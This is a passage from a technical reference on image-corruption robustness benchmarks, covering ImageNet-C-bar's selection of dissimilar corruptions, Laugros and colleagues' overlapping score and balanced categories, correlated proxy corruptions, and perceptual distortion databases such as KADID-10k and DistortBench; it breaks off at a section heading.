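Every augmentation method had a higher error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, while ordinary training had a slightly lower one. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C but more than four points apart on ImageNet-C-bar. Among the seven methods, Patch Gaussian dropped from fifth place to last, and AutoAugment rose from last to fifth, though its lead over Stylized ImageNet was only 0.1 points. The two best methods stayed in the same order.

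Error rose by 7.3 points both for Patch Gaussian and for DeepAugment combined with AugMix, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of its improvement each method kept. The combined method started with a much larger improvement and kept over half of it, whereas Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth.

The small-image version gave similar results. Patch Gaussian had a lower error than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C (17.0% against 19.4%) but a higher error on CIFAR-10-C-bar (23.8% against 21.0%). AugMix had the lowest error on both, though its error rose from 11.1% to 16.0%.

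A harder benchmark would also have raised the errors, so Mintun and colleagues tested five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness. Two had slightly higher errors on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, by 0.1 and 1.1 points, and three had lower errors, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. This is good evidence that the new corruptions are not harder in general. It also shows that the two benchmarks match in difficulty only for the ordinary ResNet-50, since ImageNet-C-bar was easier for some other networks. The test doesn't entirely exclude the effect of augmentation, because one of the five models, Noisy Student, uses it in training.

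Selection may also explain some of the loss. Several of these augmentation methods became well known because they did well on ImageNet-C, and methods picked for good results on one test usually do somewhat worse on another. AutoAugment, whose designers had searched for high clean accuracy rather than robustness, kept the largest share of its improvement, which fits both explanations. But selection alone would not explain why Patch Gaussian lost so much more than AugMix when they started from nearly the same score.

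### A few corruptions produced most of the improvement

The averages for ImageNet-C-bar depend heavily on which corruptions it includes. Mintun and colleagues calculated that without blue noise and the checkerboard, ordinary training would have an error of 57.4%, AutoAugment 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%. AugMix would still be about three points better, at 54.3%. AutoAugment's improvement over ordinary training came almost entirely from those two of the ten corruptions.

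Blue noise is the more troubling of the two because it may not belong in the benchmark. It scatters dark pixels over the image, and Mintun and colleagues concede that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, which is in ImageNet-C. They call its large distance from ImageNet-C a possible failure of their measure, perhaps because impulse noise has bright pixels and blue noise has dark ones. ANT reduced the error on blue noise by 33 points. Without blue noise, ANT, AutoAugment, Stylized ImageNet and Patch Gaussian are all within 0.7 points of ordinary training (last column of the table). Removing the corruption that most resembles ImageNet-C therefore strengthens the argument for poor generalisation.

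Results on the other corruptions also varied widely. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on single-frequency stripes from 79% to 48%, but lowered the error on the harder of the two sparkles corruptions by only about two percentage points. Mintun and colleagues conclude that single benchmarks and aggregate scores are probably not enough to judge robustness to unknown corruptions.

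Spatial frequency may explain part of the pattern without a feature space. On brown noise, which is concentrated at low frequencies, ordinary training had an error of 37.5%, Patch Gaussian 38.9% and ANT 41.0%. The three methods ranked in the same order on plasma noise, which is also smooth and cloud-like. Yin and colleagues had already found that training on noise can make a network less robust at low frequencies. Mintun and colleagues accept that frequency can affect errors independently of resemblance, and they use it to explain the result for Stylized ImageNet, which doesn't look like any of the corruptions. Stylized ImageNet mainly changes texture, so it may help mostly at high frequencies, and ImageNet-C-bar has fewer high-frequency corruptions than ImageNet-C.

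### What kind of unlikeness this is

Mintun and colleagues call their distance "perceptual", but they calculated it from a classifier's internal values and did not measure human perception. Using such features is a common shortcut in image research, but blue noise shows that the classifier and a person can disagree. Other measures add human judgements. DreamSim, for example, is tuned on a large set of people's judgements of similarity (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*). A selection based on such a measure might have rejected blue noise, though nobody appears to have tried it.

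A network's features may be more relevant than human judgement for detecting inflated scores, because two transforms that look different to people could still affect a network similarly, so that learning from one helps with the other. But the distance should then be judged by how well it predicts errors, and it predicts them badly for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. The selection procedure cannot correct for these failures.

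Distance from ImageNet-C also doesn't measure how common a corruption is. Concentric sine waves, for example, rarely appear in photographs. The set is not wholly artificial, because the filters that Mintun and colleagues adapted are closer to photo-editing effects than to accidents of photography, and edited pictures are common online. But their procedure doesn't check how often any of the 30 candidates occurs. If ImageNet-C had covered common corruptions well, a search for corruptions far from it would have tended to find rare ones.

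Later researchers have described ImageNet-C-bar in ways that do not fit how it was built. Mintun and colleagues chose its ten corruptions to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, and took care to make the benchmark no harder than ImageNet-C for an ordinary network. But Muthukumar and colleagues say that the corruptions came from "a larger set of real-world corruptions", and Siedel and colleagues cite the benchmark as an example of "particularly challenging" corruptions.

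The results of Siedel and colleagues show that this distance does not make the benchmark neutral between training methods. They compared AugMix with a combination of Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. They also tested Random Erasing, which blanks out part of each training image.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C-bar |
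|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6 | 70.5 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| Random Erasing | 72.9 | 78.4 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Random Erasing and noise | 85.0 | 81.4 | 27.5 | 33.3 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 74.6 | 80.3 | 30.3 | 38.2 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 82.5 | 36.1 | 34.0 |

On TinyImageNet, AugMix beats Mixup and CutMix by 5.8 points on the old corruptions but trails them by 4.2 on the new ones. Random Erasing barely helps on CIFAR-10-C but gains almost eight points on CIFAR-10-C-bar, possibly because some of the new corruptions, such as the checkerboard, hide parts of the picture, as Random Erasing does. If so, augmentations that resemble the new benchmark's corruptions can inflate scores on it, the same problem Mintun and colleagues had warned about with the old one.

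The same table gives some independent support for their warning. Siedel and colleagues excluded from training every type of noise that appears in the test sets. Adding the remaining types to Random Erasing still raised accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10-C, compared with three on CIFAR-10-C-bar. One would expect this difference if different kinds of noise are similar enough that training on some helps a network handle others.

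A test can also differ from ImageNet-C by using no corruptions at all. *ImageNet-D* (2024) uses synthetic pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, and reports that Stylized ImageNet, AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment do not improve accuracy on them. This result limits what a good ImageNet-C score can mean, but ImageNet-D tests whether a model recognises an object in an odd setting, not whether it tolerates a damaged image. Choosing a test because it is unlike ImageNet-C therefore requires deciding which differences are relevant, as Mintun and colleagues did when they drew up their list of 30 filters.

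Mintun and colleagues also suggest using the distance to find synthetic corruptions that are as close as possible to real ones. They think differences in this closeness may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to real images.

### Held-out sets of transforms

Mintun and colleagues also propose a change in how researchers use corruptions. In their view, corruption robustness is a second learning problem on top of classification, with augmentations as the training set and corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations. With so little data, standard practice in machine learning would be to develop a method on a validation set and measure its final performance on a test set not used in development.

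They recommend the same for transforms, with one group of corruptions used for tuning and a dissimilar group for the final test. Both groups are applied to the usual ImageNet validation images, since only the kind of corruption has to be new in the final test. A method tuned to cope with noise and blur would then be tested on other kinds of corruption.

ImageNet-C comes with four extra corruptions for tuning. Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main fifteen to test generality, but researchers still use them that way. *BIRD* (2025), a method for transferring robustness from one network to another, starts with "teacher" networks trained on ImageNet-C's main corruptions and evaluates the "student" networks on the four extras. *MedMNIST-C* (2024), a benchmark of corrupted medical images, comes closer to the proposal. It evaluates its own augmentation method once with different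 kinds of corruption in training and testing, and once with all of them.

However, a public set of transforms cannot stay held out for long. Once researchers routinely report results on ImageNet-C-bar, they can choose methods that do well on it, and the next set would have to be unlike both it and ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues published their code, so anyone can repeat the selection with new candidates, but there may be few filters left that differ from all the earlier ones and still leave a picture recognisable.

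Reporting the two benchmarks separately is still informative. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that favours the parts of a network whose output changes least when an image is corrupted. Added to AugMix, it lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1 but raised it on ImageNet-C-bar from 74.8 to 75.4. Yang and colleagues also report an average over four benchmarks, which improved by 2.5 points. Two of the four apply ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions to different sets of photographs, so these corruptions make up half of the average. Leaving out the second set of photographs reduces the improvement to 2.0 points.

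## The overlapping score: corruptions chosen to avoid redundancy

If several corruptions in a benchmark expose the same weakness, an average over corruptions counts that weakness several times. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, so a method that helps only with noise and blur can look robust in general. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici wrote two papers about this duplication in 2021. In the first, they define a score for how much two corruptions overlap, meaning that networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. In the second, they use the score to sort corruptions into categories and assemble new benchmarks.

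Looking at the images is a poor way to tell whether two corruptions overlap. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a study in which training on one blur was not enough to handle others, while Laugros and colleagues cite evidence that training on either camera-shake blur or defocus blur helps with the other. Both findings can be right, because a network trained on one blur may improve on a second and still do much worse than a network trained on that second blur. A benchmark builder therefore needs to know how much of the benefit carries over.

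### Training on one corruption and testing on another

The calculation starts from a robustness ratio, the share of its clean accuracy that a model $m$ keeps under a corruption $c$:

$$R_c^m = \frac{A_c^m}{A_{\text{clean}}^m}$$

A model that labels 80% of clean images and 40% of foggy ones correctly has a ratio of 0.5 for fog. To compare two corruptions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, Laugros and colleagues take three untrained networks of the same design and follow six steps:

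1. Apply $c_1$ to one copy of the training images and $c_2$ to another.
2. Train network $m_1$ with the first corrupted copy, $m_2$ with the second, and a standard network $s$ with clean images only.
3. Apply $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the test images.
4. Measure the accuracy of all three networks on the clean test set and on both corrupted ones.
5. Convert the accuracies into robustness ratios.
6. Combine the ratios into the overlapping score:

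$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{s}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

The first fraction divides a network's gain on $c_2$ from training on $c_1$ by its gain on $c_2$ from training on $c_2$ itself. The second fraction is the same with the corruptions swapped. If the two corruptions are identical, both fractions and the score equal 1. If training on either one does not improve performance on the other, the score is 0.

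Suppose the three networks have these ratios (the numbers are invented):

| Network | Ratio on $c_1$ | Ratio on $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Trained on $c_1$ | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Trained on $c_2$ | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Training on $c_2$ raises the ratio on $c_2$ by 0.3, and training on $c_1$ raises it by 0.1, a third as much. On $c_1$ the gains are 0.4 and 0.1, so a quarter of the benefit carries over. The score is the average of the two fractions:

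$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.3} + \frac{0.1}{0.4}\right) \approx 0.29$$

Scoring all 105 pairs in a benchmark of 15 corruptions takes only 16 networks, one trained on each corruption and one standard network, because each network can be tested on all 15 corruptions. The second paper's 40 candidate corruptions make 780 pairs and need 41 networks.

### Where the score becomes unreliable

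The fractions are unstable when training on a corruption brings little gain, because the formula sets no minimum for the denominator and no upper limit on the result. Suppose the standard network already has a ratio of 0.95 on $c_2$, the network trained on $c_2$ reaches 0.96, and the network trained on $c_1$ reaches 0.97. The first fraction is then 0.02/0.01, or 2, which would mean that training on $c_1$ improves robustness to $c_2$ twice as much as training on $c_2$ itself. If the network trained on $c_2$ had reached only 0.95, the fraction would be undefined. If both networks had done slightly worse than the standard one, with 0.94 for the network trained on $c_2$ and 0.93 for the one trained on $c_1$, the two negative differences would again give 2, and shared harm would count as overlap.

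Among the ImageNet-C corruptions, this is most likely to matter for brightness. The error rates that Hendrycks and Dietterich published imply that an ordinary ResNet-50 has a robustness ratio of about 0.89 on brightness and 0.31 on impulse noise. If training can raise the ratio to at most 1, a measurement error of 0.02 in the numerator changes the fraction by at least 0.18 for brightness, while the change for impulse noise can be as little as 0.03.

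Dividing by clean accuracy can also inflate the score. If training on $c_1$ lowers a network's clean accuracy from 80% to 76% and leaves its accuracy on $c_2$ at 40%, the ratio for $c_2$ rises from 0.50 to 0.53. The score then includes a small benefit, although the network recognises no more images corrupted with $c_2$ than before.

The score also can't distinguish unrelated corruptions from conflicting ones, because the formula replaces every negative average with zero. Yin and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise made their networks worse at handling contrast changes, and *Robust Weight Signatures* (2023) notes that different categories of corruption may offset each other's robustness. Conflicting pairs are valuable in a benchmark because they expose methods that gain robustness to one corruption by losing robustness to another. A pair also scores zero if training on $c_1$ helps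 with $c_2$ as much as training on $c_2$ hurts with $c_1$.

### What ImageNet-C counts more than once

Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions. They trained ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet category, and corrupted half the images in each training batch. The experiment required training 30 networks and took two weeks on one graphics processor.

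The three noises overlapped strongly with one another, and they also formed a larger overlapping group with the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. All of these corruptions damage fine texture, which fits the earlier finding by Yin and colleagues that models robust to one high-frequency corruption tend to be robust to others.

The two designs gave very similar results, and Laugros and colleagues suggest that the score does not depend on architecture. Two convolutional designs trained in the same way are weak evidence for that. But the thirty networks cover fifteen corruptions and two designs, with only one training run for each combination, so the agreement is also a rough check that the pattern isn't an accident of individual runs.

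*Robust Weight Signatures* (2023) partly confirms this using a different method. It compares the changes that robust training makes to a network's weights and finds that related corruptions produce changes in similar directions. The resulting groups match Hendrycks and Dietterich's four categories: noise, blur, weather and digital. Training on one corruption and testing on the others showed the same pattern.

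An older experiment seems to contradict the overlap between noises. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch on single distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and vice versa. Even a network trained on every distortion except one of these noises scored only 11 to 14% on the missing one, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained only on that noise.

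The training recipes differ enough to explain at least part of the disagreement. Laugros and colleagues mixed clean and corrupted images, while the single-distortion networks of Geirhos and colleagues saw only distorted ones. Geirhos and colleagues also converted the pictures to greyscale and cut the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. Two years later, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reported that training on Gaussian and speckle noise generalises well to unseen corruptions if the noise is properly tuned, and that a ResNet-50 trained this way matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C. An overlapping score therefore depends on the training recipe and the strengths of the two corruptions, and a benchmark builder who changes the recipe may get a different matrix.

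### Why overlap unbalances the average

Laugros and colleagues call a benchmark unbalanced if robustness to the whole benchmark is more closely correlated with robustness to one of its corruptions than with robustness to another. They look for this by averaging each corruption's overlap with the others. The reasoning is easy to check with ordinary correlations. Let $x_i$ be a model's score on corruption $i$ and $\bar{x}$ its average over $k$ corruptions. If the scores vary equally across models and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between corruptions $i$ and $j$, then

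$$\text{corr}(x_i, \bar{x}) = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_j \rho_{ij}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{a,b}\rho_{ab}}}$$

The denominator is the same for every corruption, so the one with the highest average correlation also correlates most strongly with the benchmark's average. If three noises correlate at 0.9 with one another and not at all with a fourth corruption, brightness, then each noise has a correlation of 0.91 with the benchmark's average, and brightness has 0.33. A researcher who improves the average has probably improved robustness to noise but may not have improved robustness to brightness.

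To see whether this happened in practice, Laugros and colleagues divided ImageNet-C into the eight corruptions with the most overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They then scored an ordinary ResNet-50 and four published models known for doing well on ImageNet-C. The table gives mean corruption errors (lower is better), with each model's gain over the ordinary network in brackets. The last two columns give results for corruptions from outside ImageNet-C.

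| Model | Eight most overlapping | Seven others | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 71 (10) | 68 (5) | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 (15) | 65 (8) | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 (21) | 68 (5) | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 (22) | 63 (10) | 60 | 72 |

Stylized ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment gained about twice as much on the first group as on the second, and ANT gained about four times as much. The ordinary network's higher starting error on the first group explains little of this difference, because as a share of each group's starting error, the gains were still 12 to 27% on the first group and 7 to 14% on the second.

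The split is not exact, since JPEG compression overlaps with the texture-damaging corruptions but is in the second group here. Moving it would be a small change, and the weight given to each group matters more. The eight corruptions make up 53% of ImageNet-C's score, and on these figures ANT beats AugMix only if they make up more than a third.

Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains directly to ImageNet-C's imbalance, because researchers had used the benchmark to judge their methods. That is plausible for AugMix and DeepAugment. But ANT trains on noise and would help most with noise whatever benchmark its designers had used, and Stylized ImageNet mainly changes texture. The table shows that the average favours the corruptions these methods handle well, but it can't show that the benchmark caused the methods to have those strengths.

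### Two corruptions that ImageNet-C doesn't cover

The score can also show what a benchmark lacks. Laugros and colleagues call a corruption covered if robustness to the benchmark implies robustness to that corruption. (PRIME used the same word for how closely random alterations approach ImageNet-C's images.) If a new corruption has an overlapping score of zero with every corruption in the benchmark, a good result on the benchmark gives no reason to expect a good result on the new corruption.

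They tried further common corruptions, including sheared images, simulated rain and coarser pixel values, and found two that did not overlap with any of the fifteen. "Border" paints a frame of a single random shade around the picture, 10 to 45 pixels thick. On a 224-pixel image, that hides 17% to 64% of the area. "Obstruction" places a single-shade square with sides of 50 to 120 pixels at a random position, hiding 5% to 29%.

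Three of the four robust models did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both border and obstruction. DeepAugment, which had the lowest errors on ImageNet-C, had the highest errors on these two corruptions. AugMix was slightly better than the ordinary network on border and no different on obstruction. The corruption error doesn't separate robustness from clean accuracy, so a model that had lost some accuracy on clean images would also look worse here. Still, the result shows that a low error on ImageNet-C doesn't guarantee that a model will do well when something blocks the view.

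That gap matters in practice because obstructions, though uncommon in the photographs that Chiu and colleagues studied, often left a picture unrecognisable. A list of everyday causes could include a finger over the lens, but the overlap score also gives a reason to believe that the existing fifteen corruptions don't already test for it.

The first paper ends with the rule that a builder should add a corruption only if it overlaps with none already in the benchmark. If the builder applies this rule literally, the resulting benchmark depends on the order in which they consider the candidates. Suppose $a$ overlaps with $b$, and $b$ with $c$, but $a$ and $c$ don't overlap. Starting with $b$ excludes the other two, so the benchmark has one corruption, while starting with $a$ gives two, $a$ and $c$. Requiring exactly zero overlap is also very strict for a score that comes from a few noisy training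 runs.

### Forty candidates in six categories

The second paper drops the rule that no two corruptions in a benchmark may overlap, and uses clustering instead. Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlaps among 40 candidate corruptions and grouped those with similar patterns of overlap, which produced six categories. A benchmark's builder then decides how many categories to represent and how many corruptions to take from each.

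In a test of the categories on 21 models, robustness to two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for two from different categories. This is the strongest evidence in either paper that overlap measures something general, because the categories came from a separate set of networks, each trained on a single corruption.

Laugros and colleagues then varied three properties of a benchmark and measured how well its scores predicted robustness to natural distribution shifts. Predictions improved when a benchmark covered more categories, represented them more evenly, and contained more corruptions. In the published code, bds-ailab's *common_corruption_benchmark*, one program generates 1,000 random benchmarks with $n$ categories and $k$ corruptions from each. Another swaps corruptions between categories until the numbers per category have a chosen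 standard deviation. For twelve corruptions in six categories, the standard deviation is 0 with two per category and about 1.5 with 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

The benefit of size may look odd in a method for avoiding redundancy, since adding a second corruption from a category adds overlap. But a single corruption is an imperfect sample of its category. If all the corruptions in a category correlate at $\rho$, and two researchers each average over $k$ different ones from that category, their results have a correlation of

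$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.67$, this is 0.67 for one corruption each, 0.80 for two and 0.91 for five. Some redundancy makes the result depend less on which blur or noise the builder picked, provided every category has the same amount.

The method therefore narrows the choice of corruptions but doesn't settle it. Even if each of the six categories had only six candidates, there would be 15 ways to pick two from each, and $15^6$, or about 11 million, different benchmarks with the same balance. Laugros and colleagues released one selection built on these principles as ImageNet-Syn2Nat, short for "synthetic to natural".

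### How well the selections predict natural shifts

The second paper judges a selection by whether models that do well on it also do well on five existing test sets:

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected much as the original ones were |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because an existing network misclassified them |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions and places |
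| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings |

The programs collect accuracies for each robust model and for an ordinarily trained counterpart. Comparing the two can separate the contribution of a robustness method from that of a better network design.

| Correlation with robustness to natural shifts | New selections | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
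| Mean over the five test sets | 0.748 | 0.702 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.785 | 0.857 |
| Mean over the other four | 0.739 | 0.663 |

The new selections predicted the average better than ImageNet-C did, but were worse at predicting ImageNet-V2. The overall difference of 0.046 is small. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.87. Using the same models for both benchmarks makes the comparison more precise than this interval implies, but models that share designs and training data provide less information than 21 independent ones.

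The new selections also had an advantage. The programs that compare settings for the number of categories, size and balance use the same five test sets that are then used to compare the selections with ImageNet-C. Settings that do well on those five would probably do a little less well on a sixth.

A more basic doubt is whether the five datasets used for the correlations represent image corruption. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings and ImageNet-R largely of artworks, rather than damaged photographs. A network may fail on a sketch because it relies on colour and texture, which has little to do with a dirty lens. The other three contain photographs, but their difficulty comes mostly from the choice of pictures, objects and viewpoints. A selection of corruptions that predicts robustness on all five might be a good general test of a model without being the best test for fog or camera shake.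 Real bad-weather images are more direct evidence of robustness to fog.

The ImageNet-V2 result fits this doubt but doesn't prove it. Of the five test sets, ImageNet-V2 is the most similar to the photographs that ImageNet-C corrupts, and ImageNet-C's older, unbalanced list of corruptions does better on it. The average over these five very different test sets also depends on how they are weighted, and ImageNet-C would come out ahead if ImageNet-V2 received more than about half of the total weight.

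### Equal weights for categories are also a choice

In the invented example near the beginning of this reference, adding two more noises to a four-part benchmark changed the winner. Balancing the categories prevents this, because the three noises then share one category's weight and model B still wins by five points.

Someone still has to decide how much weight each category gets. Laugros and colleagues argue that resisting several kinds of blur is no more valuable than resisting changes in lighting. But in the blind photographers' pictures that Chiu and colleagues examined, blur was nearly four times as common as bad lighting. An application for these users might reasonably give blur more weight, and ImageNet-C's excess of blurs would serve it better than a balanced list. Overlap is measured on networks, so a score of zero between two corruptions doesn't show how often either one occurs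 or how much harm an error would do.

The categories also depend on which 40 candidates are in the pool. Adding another ordinary blur should change little, but adding several corruptions of a new kind could create a seventh category, which would reduce the weight of each original category from 16.7% to 14.3%. The method therefore protects against duplicates of what is already in the pool, but it doesn't correct for a pool that is too narrow or full of odd corruptions. A filter that no camera produces could form its own category because nothing else in the pool resembles it.

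Researchers can use the published code to repeat the process with other candidates. bds-ailab archived the code in April 2026, so it no longer receives updates, and the listed software versions date from about 2020 and 2021. Anyone who wants categories for current models would need to retrain the networks in any case.

### Keeping correlated corruptions on purpose

Correlation between corruptions can also be used to save money on testing. *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Robust-Ego3D, a benchmark for systems that work out a camera's movement from video while making a 3D model of the scene. Testing a new system on the whole benchmark is expensive because it has 124 disturbed settings and 1,000 videos, with each test run three times in eight scenes.

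Xu and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the errors under different corruptions and looked for the corruptions that best matched the rest. Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and spatter correlated highly with the others, and they recommend these four as proxies. A developer could run them and skip many of the remaining tests. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies give only a rough estimate and may miss specific effects.

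This reverses the ranking in the first Laugros paper. A corruption that correlates with all the others is the best proxy for them, so it adds the least to a balanced benchmark. Border and obstruction, which overlap with nothing in ImageNet-C, would be among the first corruptions dropped from a list of proxies. In the four-corruption example above, a developer could estimate the average well from a single noise corruption (a correlation of 0.91) but would learn almost nothing about brightness.

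The proxies also preserve rankings better than the size of a failure. Xu and colleagues found that environmental effects such as fog and snow were the most challenging image corruptions, followed by sensor noise. Three of the four proxies are types of noise, so a system could rank as expected against other systems and still perform much worse in fog than the short test suggests.

The correlations may be partly due to differences in the systems' general quality. Xu and colleagues correlated the errors without subtracting each system's error on clean video. Their main comparison has six system configurations. The weakest, iMAP, has a clean error of 12 centimetres, while the others have errors between 0.4 and 1.5 centimetres. A system that far behind will come last or nearly last under most mild corruptions, which makes the rankings similar even if the corruptions have nothing else in common.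 Laugros and colleagues at least used ratios that compare each model with its own clean accuracy.

*CrowdCC* keeps similar corruptions for diagnosis, but it also measures how redundant they are. For each of its 23 corruptions, it records how much each of 26 models' counting error rises on each of four datasets. It then computes the rank correlation between these increases for every pair of corruptions. Of the 253 pairs, only one exceeded 0.90, and seven more were between 0.80 and 0.90.

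The highest correlation, 0.944, was between lens flare and haze that thickens with distance. *CrowdCC* puts them in separate families because haze arises in the scene and flare inside the lens. The next highest named pair, at 0.890, is vignetting, which darkens the corners of a picture, and a shadow across the scene. Testing both corruptions in either pair adds little to a comparison of models. But the difference between flare and haze can matter to an engineer, who might fix flare with a lens hood or a better coating, neither of which would reduce haze.

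Families based on physical causes also separate the corruptions less sharply than clustering by overlap does. In *CrowdCC*, the median correlation was 0.659 within families and 0.506 between them, whereas the categories of Laugros and colleagues averaged 0.67 within and 0.10 between. The tasks and measures differ, so the figures are only loosely comparable. Some of the correlation between families may come from the datasets. A model's error on clean images was typically about 8 people on one dataset and 63 on another, so the same added error is a much larger percentage increase on the first. That would raise the percentage increases for all corruptions on that dataset together, making the corruptions look more redundant than they are for a user who counts only one kind of crowd.

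## Human perception as the guide to corruption types and strengths

Benchmark builders also use human perception to sort corruptions into types and to decide how strong each one should be. Researchers have mostly done the sorting by eye, while the work on strength draws on experiments with thousands of participants.

### Sorting distortions by their visible effect

The habit of sorting by appearance comes from research on image quality, which tries to predict how good a picture will look to people. To build KADID-10k, a widely used database in this field released in 2019, Lin, Hosu and Saupe applied 25 distortions at five levels to 81 photographs, producing 10,125 distorted pictures (*DeepFL-IQA*, 2020). They collected 30 ratings of each picture from a pool of 2,209 crowdworkers, who saw the original next to the distorted copy and rated the damage from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying).

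*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tests vision-language models with all 25 distortions from KADID-10k. It merges KADID-10k's seventh group into the others and adds clockwise and counterclockwise rotation, for a total of 27 distortions in six categories.

| KADID-10k group | Distortions | Category in *DistortBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Gaussian, lens, motion | Blur |
| Colour | Diffusion, shift, fewer colours, two changes of saturation | Colour |
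| Compression | JPEG, JPEG2000 | Compression |
| Noise | White, white in the colour components, impulse, multiplicative, denoising | Noise |
| Brightness | Brighten, darken, mean shift | Luminance |
| Spatial | Jitter, displaced patches, pixelation, fewer brightness levels, colour blocks | Spatial (with rotation) |
| Sharpness and contrast | Over-sharpening, contrast change | Spatial; luminance |

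Some of these groups reflect how a distortion is made more than how it looks. "Denoising" adds noise and then removes it with a neural network, which leaves the picture too smooth, so it looks more like a mild blur than like noise. Precedent and presumed frequency, rather than perception, guided the choice of which distortions to include, much as they did for ImageNet-C and its successors. Lin and colleagues took 13 from an older database and added 12 to imitate faults common in everyday pictures, such as lens blur from bad focus.

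### What DistortBench measures

*DistortBench* tests whether a model can identify a distortion and its level. Goyal and colleagues applied the 27 distortions at five levels to 100 photographs, which gave 13,500 pictures, and wrote a multiple-choice question for each. The model receives only the distorted picture and four options, such as "Gaussian blur, level 3". Of the three wrong options, one has the wrong level, one has the wrong type, and one has both wrong.

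The best of the 18 models, Qwen3.5 27B, answered 61.9% correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 51.6%. Larger models were not reliably better, and step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy in four of five comparisons. Three people with imaging experience answered questions on 256 of the pictures. They averaged 60.2% individually, and their majority answer was right on 65.7% of the pictures where at least two of them agreed. If the 23 pictures on which all three disagreed count as wrong, the majority score falls to 59.8%, so the results don't show that people are better than the best model.

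The people named the type correctly 83.6% of the time, but the level only 69.9%. Some of the mildest levels barely distort the image. For example, the weakest Gaussian blur has a width of 0.1 pixels, which leaves a photograph virtually unchanged, so a correct answer there is partly guesswork.

The options also hint at the correct answer. It is usually the only option that shares its type with one alternative and its level with another, so a test-taker who noticed the pattern could often answer without looking at the picture. The scores suggest that neither the people nor the models consistently used the pattern, but its presence makes the 25% baseline for guessing too low.

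Naming a distortion is also a different ability from staying accurate under it. A model could recognise motion blur but misread the blurred road sign, or read the sign correctly without identifying the blur. Training for robustness might make naming harder, because it rewards a model for responding to clean and damaged pictures in the same way. On average, the 18 models identified JPEG compression and its level 58.7% of the time, which made it one of the easier distortions to name. Yet strong JPEG compression had hardly lowered models' scores in *VLM-RobustBench*. A high score on *DistortBench* is therefore useful evidence about a model that sorts or repairs damaged pictures, but little evidence of corruption robustness.

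### Levels that look evenly spaced

Lin and colleagues set KADID-10k's distortion levels by hand on a small set of pictures, aiming for quality to fall in even steps. Goyal and colleagues later averaged the crowd's ratings and got 4.08, 3.52, 3.06, 2.50 and 2.01 for the five levels. These steps are nearly even, at about 0.5 each, but ratings within a level had a larger standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.9. For three of the 25 distortions, the average rating did not fall steadily. For example, people preferred some stronger sharpening and contrast settings to weaker ones.

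ImageNet-C's levels are less even. Becker and colleagues measured them with several quality indices, including LPIPS, which compares two images using a neural network's features and gives higher values for larger differences. At level 3, Gaussian noise scored 0.513 and a change of saturation only 0.083. Elastic transformation scored 0.511 at level 2 but 0.207 at level 3, so the supposedly stronger setting changed the image less by this measure. They also found that ImageNet-C's corruptions generally hurt an object detector more than KADID-10k's did at the same level. That makes sense, because ImageNet-C was designed to stress models, whereas KADID-10k was designed to cover a range of visual quality.

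Even perfectly spaced quality levels wouldn't be evenly spaced in how hard the images are to recognize, because the crowdworkers judged how annoying the damage was. A toucan can still be easy to recognize in a picture with very annoying damage. To use people as a standard for classifiers, researchers have to ask them what the picture shows.

### A measure of visible change

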